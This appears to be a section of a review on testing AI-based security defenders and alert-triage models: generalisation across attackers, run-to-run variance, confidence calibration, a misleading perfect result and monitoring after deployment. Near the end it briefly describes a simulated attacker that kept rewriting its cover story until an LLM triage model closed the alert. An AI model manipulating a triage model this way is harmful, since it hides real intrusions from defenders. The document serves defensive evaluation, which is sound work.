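A system can pass all of these tests on familiar attacks and fail on others. McFadden and colleagues trained each defender in MiniCAGE against one of three opponents: an attacker that heads straight for the critical server, an attacker that tries to take over the whole network on the way, or a mixture of the two. They then tested each defender against all three, with zero as the best possible score.

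| Trained against | Tested on direct attacker | Tested on roaming attacker | Tested on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Roaming attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained on the direct attacker lost more than five times as many points against the roaming one. McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture helps, and it does improve the worst result, from −104.1 to −79.2. But the averages in the last column, −60.2 and −61.4, are nearly the same. A reviewer who saw only the average would think the two defenders were equally safe, so reviewers need the score against each attacker.

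Small changes to the test can have a similar effect. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Simplified tests can also make a system look better than it is. In another of the review's experiments, software that searches websites for a common type of flaw found 88.5% of the flaws on sites that didn't filter their input, but only 41.1% on sites that did. About 41% of the papers in the review used test environments that were at least partly too simple.

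Two thirds of the papers did not properly examine how much results vary between training runs. McFadden and colleagues recommend training at least five times, and 20 or 50 times to support stronger claims. One run is not enough because results can vary widely, as they did between Canale's GRPO runs.

Rice and colleagues found even larger differences. They fixed some faults in the training code of one CAGE 4 defender and trained it three times. The new copies scored between −190 and −317, while the published version scored −191 when they tested it.

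A trained system can also score differently each time it runs, because many policies choose their actions partly at random. The CAGE 4 evaluation fixes the random events on the network but not the policy's own choices, and those choices caused about 89% of the variation between episodes for the same defender. Two tests of the same policy differed by up to 14.9 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the competition's leaderboard.

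If the spread between runs is larger than the improvement the developer claims, that is a bad result. A developer can reasonably train several copies and keep the best, but then has to test that copy again on attacks that weren't used to choose it, since some of its lead will have been luck.

### Check the stated confidence against outcomes

If a system reports its confidence in each decision, the reviewer can group the decisions by confidence and check how many in each group were right. About one in ten of the alerts it closes with a confidence of 0.9 should turn out to be attacks. The result is bad if the share is much higher, or if the system reports the same confidence for every decision.

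Canale's trained models had both problems. They reported 0.9 confidence in every answer because every example in their supervised training contained that number. Of the 285 test alerts that the first GRPO run closed, 128 (45%) were attacks. That share would be lower in use because the test data contained far more attacks than real alerts would, so this check also needs a realistic mix of alerts. But safe and risky closures can't be told apart by a constant 0.9 at any attack rate, which is why it disabled Canale's confidence rule.

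Canale suggests leaving confidence out of the training examples and instead calculating it from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, adjusted to match results on held-out alerts. Nobody has tested this on these models yet.

The commercial models varied their confidence, but it wasn't very informative. Canale measured it with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

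where the outcome is 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. Gemini 4 scored 0.18 and flash-lite 0.25. A model that always said 0.5 would also score 0.25.

Poorly calibrated confidence is also common outside security. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence clusters around a few values. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence did not fix this by itself, but an extra round of supervised training beforehand helped. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were consistently overconfident, though their confidence was still useful for ranking answers. A triage team could therefore use it to decide what to read first, but the overconfidence makes it unsuitable for deciding what to close.

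Showing analysts misleading confidence scores may lead to more missed threats. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated this with recorded network traffic and two conventional detectors.

| What the simulated analyst does | Missed attacks, detector 1 | False alarms, detector 1 | Missed attacks, detector 2 | False alarms, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
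| Follows the detector's label (cut-off of 0.5) | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Sees the raw confidence and escalates from 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Sees a corrected probability and escalates from 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

When analysts saw the raw confidence, misses rose by 37% with the first detector but hardly at all with the second, where the total cost fell slightly because there were fewer false alarms. Misses then dropped sharply with the corrected probability and the lower cut-off. The break-even formula gives this cut-off if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

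No people took part, so the simulation can't show how analysts react to a confidence figure. Each "analyst" is a cut-off, and raising a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 can never reduce misses. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a corrected probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but it never changes a decision because those alerts are already far above the 0.09 threshold for escalation. They have designed a follow-up with 40 participants, but for now Bono's trial with Microsoft analysts is much better evidence of how people respond to a model's advice.

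### A perfect result on one side

Ghifiardi and Rachman's study of 74,909 real alerts shows how a good result on one measure can hide missed threats. Many of the alerts looked identical on the seven features the researchers used, so they sorted the alerts into 503 groups and had each method rank the groups. They report that at the main setting, which selects the top 32 groups, the learned policy escalated nothing harmless in any of five training runs.

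They also report the policy's ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless alert. Random scoring would give 0.5. The learned policy had a ROC-AUC of 0.488, while the anomaly detector had one of 0.713.

Ghifiardi and Rachman consider ROC-AUC inappropriate for the learned policy, because its training rewarded it for avoiding harmless escalations rather than for matching the threat labels. They have a point. ROC-AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking, while a team with a short queue cares mostly about the top, and a policy could be accurate on its first few thousand alerts and very poor on the rest. But the organisation still has to handle the rest. If the reward taught the policy to avoid harmless escalations without teaching it to recognise threats, a reviewer needs to know that.

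The top of the ranking is also less convincing when you count individual alerts. Of the policy's 1,000 highest-ranked alerts, 58% were harmless. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute this to ties between alerts with the same features, which make the order within a group arbitrary. But they also gave analysts 3,027 alerts from the policy's top 32 groups, and only 43.3% were threats, compared with 49.7% in the data as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with a harmless share of zero. Their list of corrections shows that an earlier draft put the share at about half, before they switched from counting alerts to counting groups.

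They don't report how many threats the learned policy missed, although it is possible to work out a minimum. If a queue holds K alerts and there are T threats in total, the share of threats left out is at least

1 − K/T

The reported zero holds for queues of up to about 11,000 alerts, and the data contain 37,205 threats. Even if every alert in the queue were a threat, the policy would have left out at least 70% of the threats. At the main setting, where the queue holds 3,000 to 4,000 alerts, it would have left out about 90% or more.

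This doesn't make the policy useless, since a team that can read only 3,000 alerts will miss most of 37,205 threats whatever it does. The useful comparison is how many threats each method finds with the same number of alerts. The anomaly detector found about a quarter of all threats with its 10,487 alerts. The learned policy's top 10,487 alerts contained about 14% of all threats, since 49.7% of those alerts were threats by the alert-by-alert count.

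A developer who reports the share of harmless escalations should also report the share of missed threats, for the same queue and in the same units.

### What to watch after deployment

These tests show only how a system performs on the day of testing. McFadden and colleagues warn that changes such as a software or firewall update can make a system fail silently, so the organisation has to keep testing.

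Canale repeated the tests automatically. Each night, a simulator can generate a fresh day of activity with known attacks, and the check fails if any result is more than three standard deviations worse than its reference value. This catches sudden breakages but can miss a gradual decline. One detection method normally found 76% of attacks, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the check would pass until that figure fell below 64%. The method would then be missing more than 36% of attacks, up from 24%. A team could set a narrower limit on missed threats and accept an occasional false warning from the check.

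Overall ranking measures such as ROC-AUC can stay high while the system gets worse. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of real files and tested it on the next eleven. Its ROC-AUC never fell below 0.998, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The detector caught 70% to 96% of malware from new families, compared with 97% to 99% from familiar ones. The new families' share of all malware grew from 1.3% to as much as 18%. Retraining every month kept detection at 95% or above.

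Tracking how many alerts the system raises and closes each day is therefore worthwhile. A sudden fall may mean that a source of data has stopped, though it can look like good news. When Canale removed the logs of what programs do on the company's production servers, the share of attacks found by one detection method fell from 72% to 28%. The team needs a separate warning for missing logs, because a triage model can't close or escalate an alert that was never raised.

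Repeated attempts are another sign to look for. Canale's simulated attacker kept rewriting its cover story until the model closed the alert, but the model called the activity malicious in more than 80% of the attempts. A person should review a run of "malicious" verdicts on the same account or machine, even if a "benign" one follows.

None of these signals reveals an attack that the system has let through, so random checks of allowed activity have to continue as long as the system is in use. Developers also need to replace the held-out attacks once they have used them to adjust the system, because those attacks are no longer new to it. The full set of tests is worth repeating whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or the detection rules that feed it.
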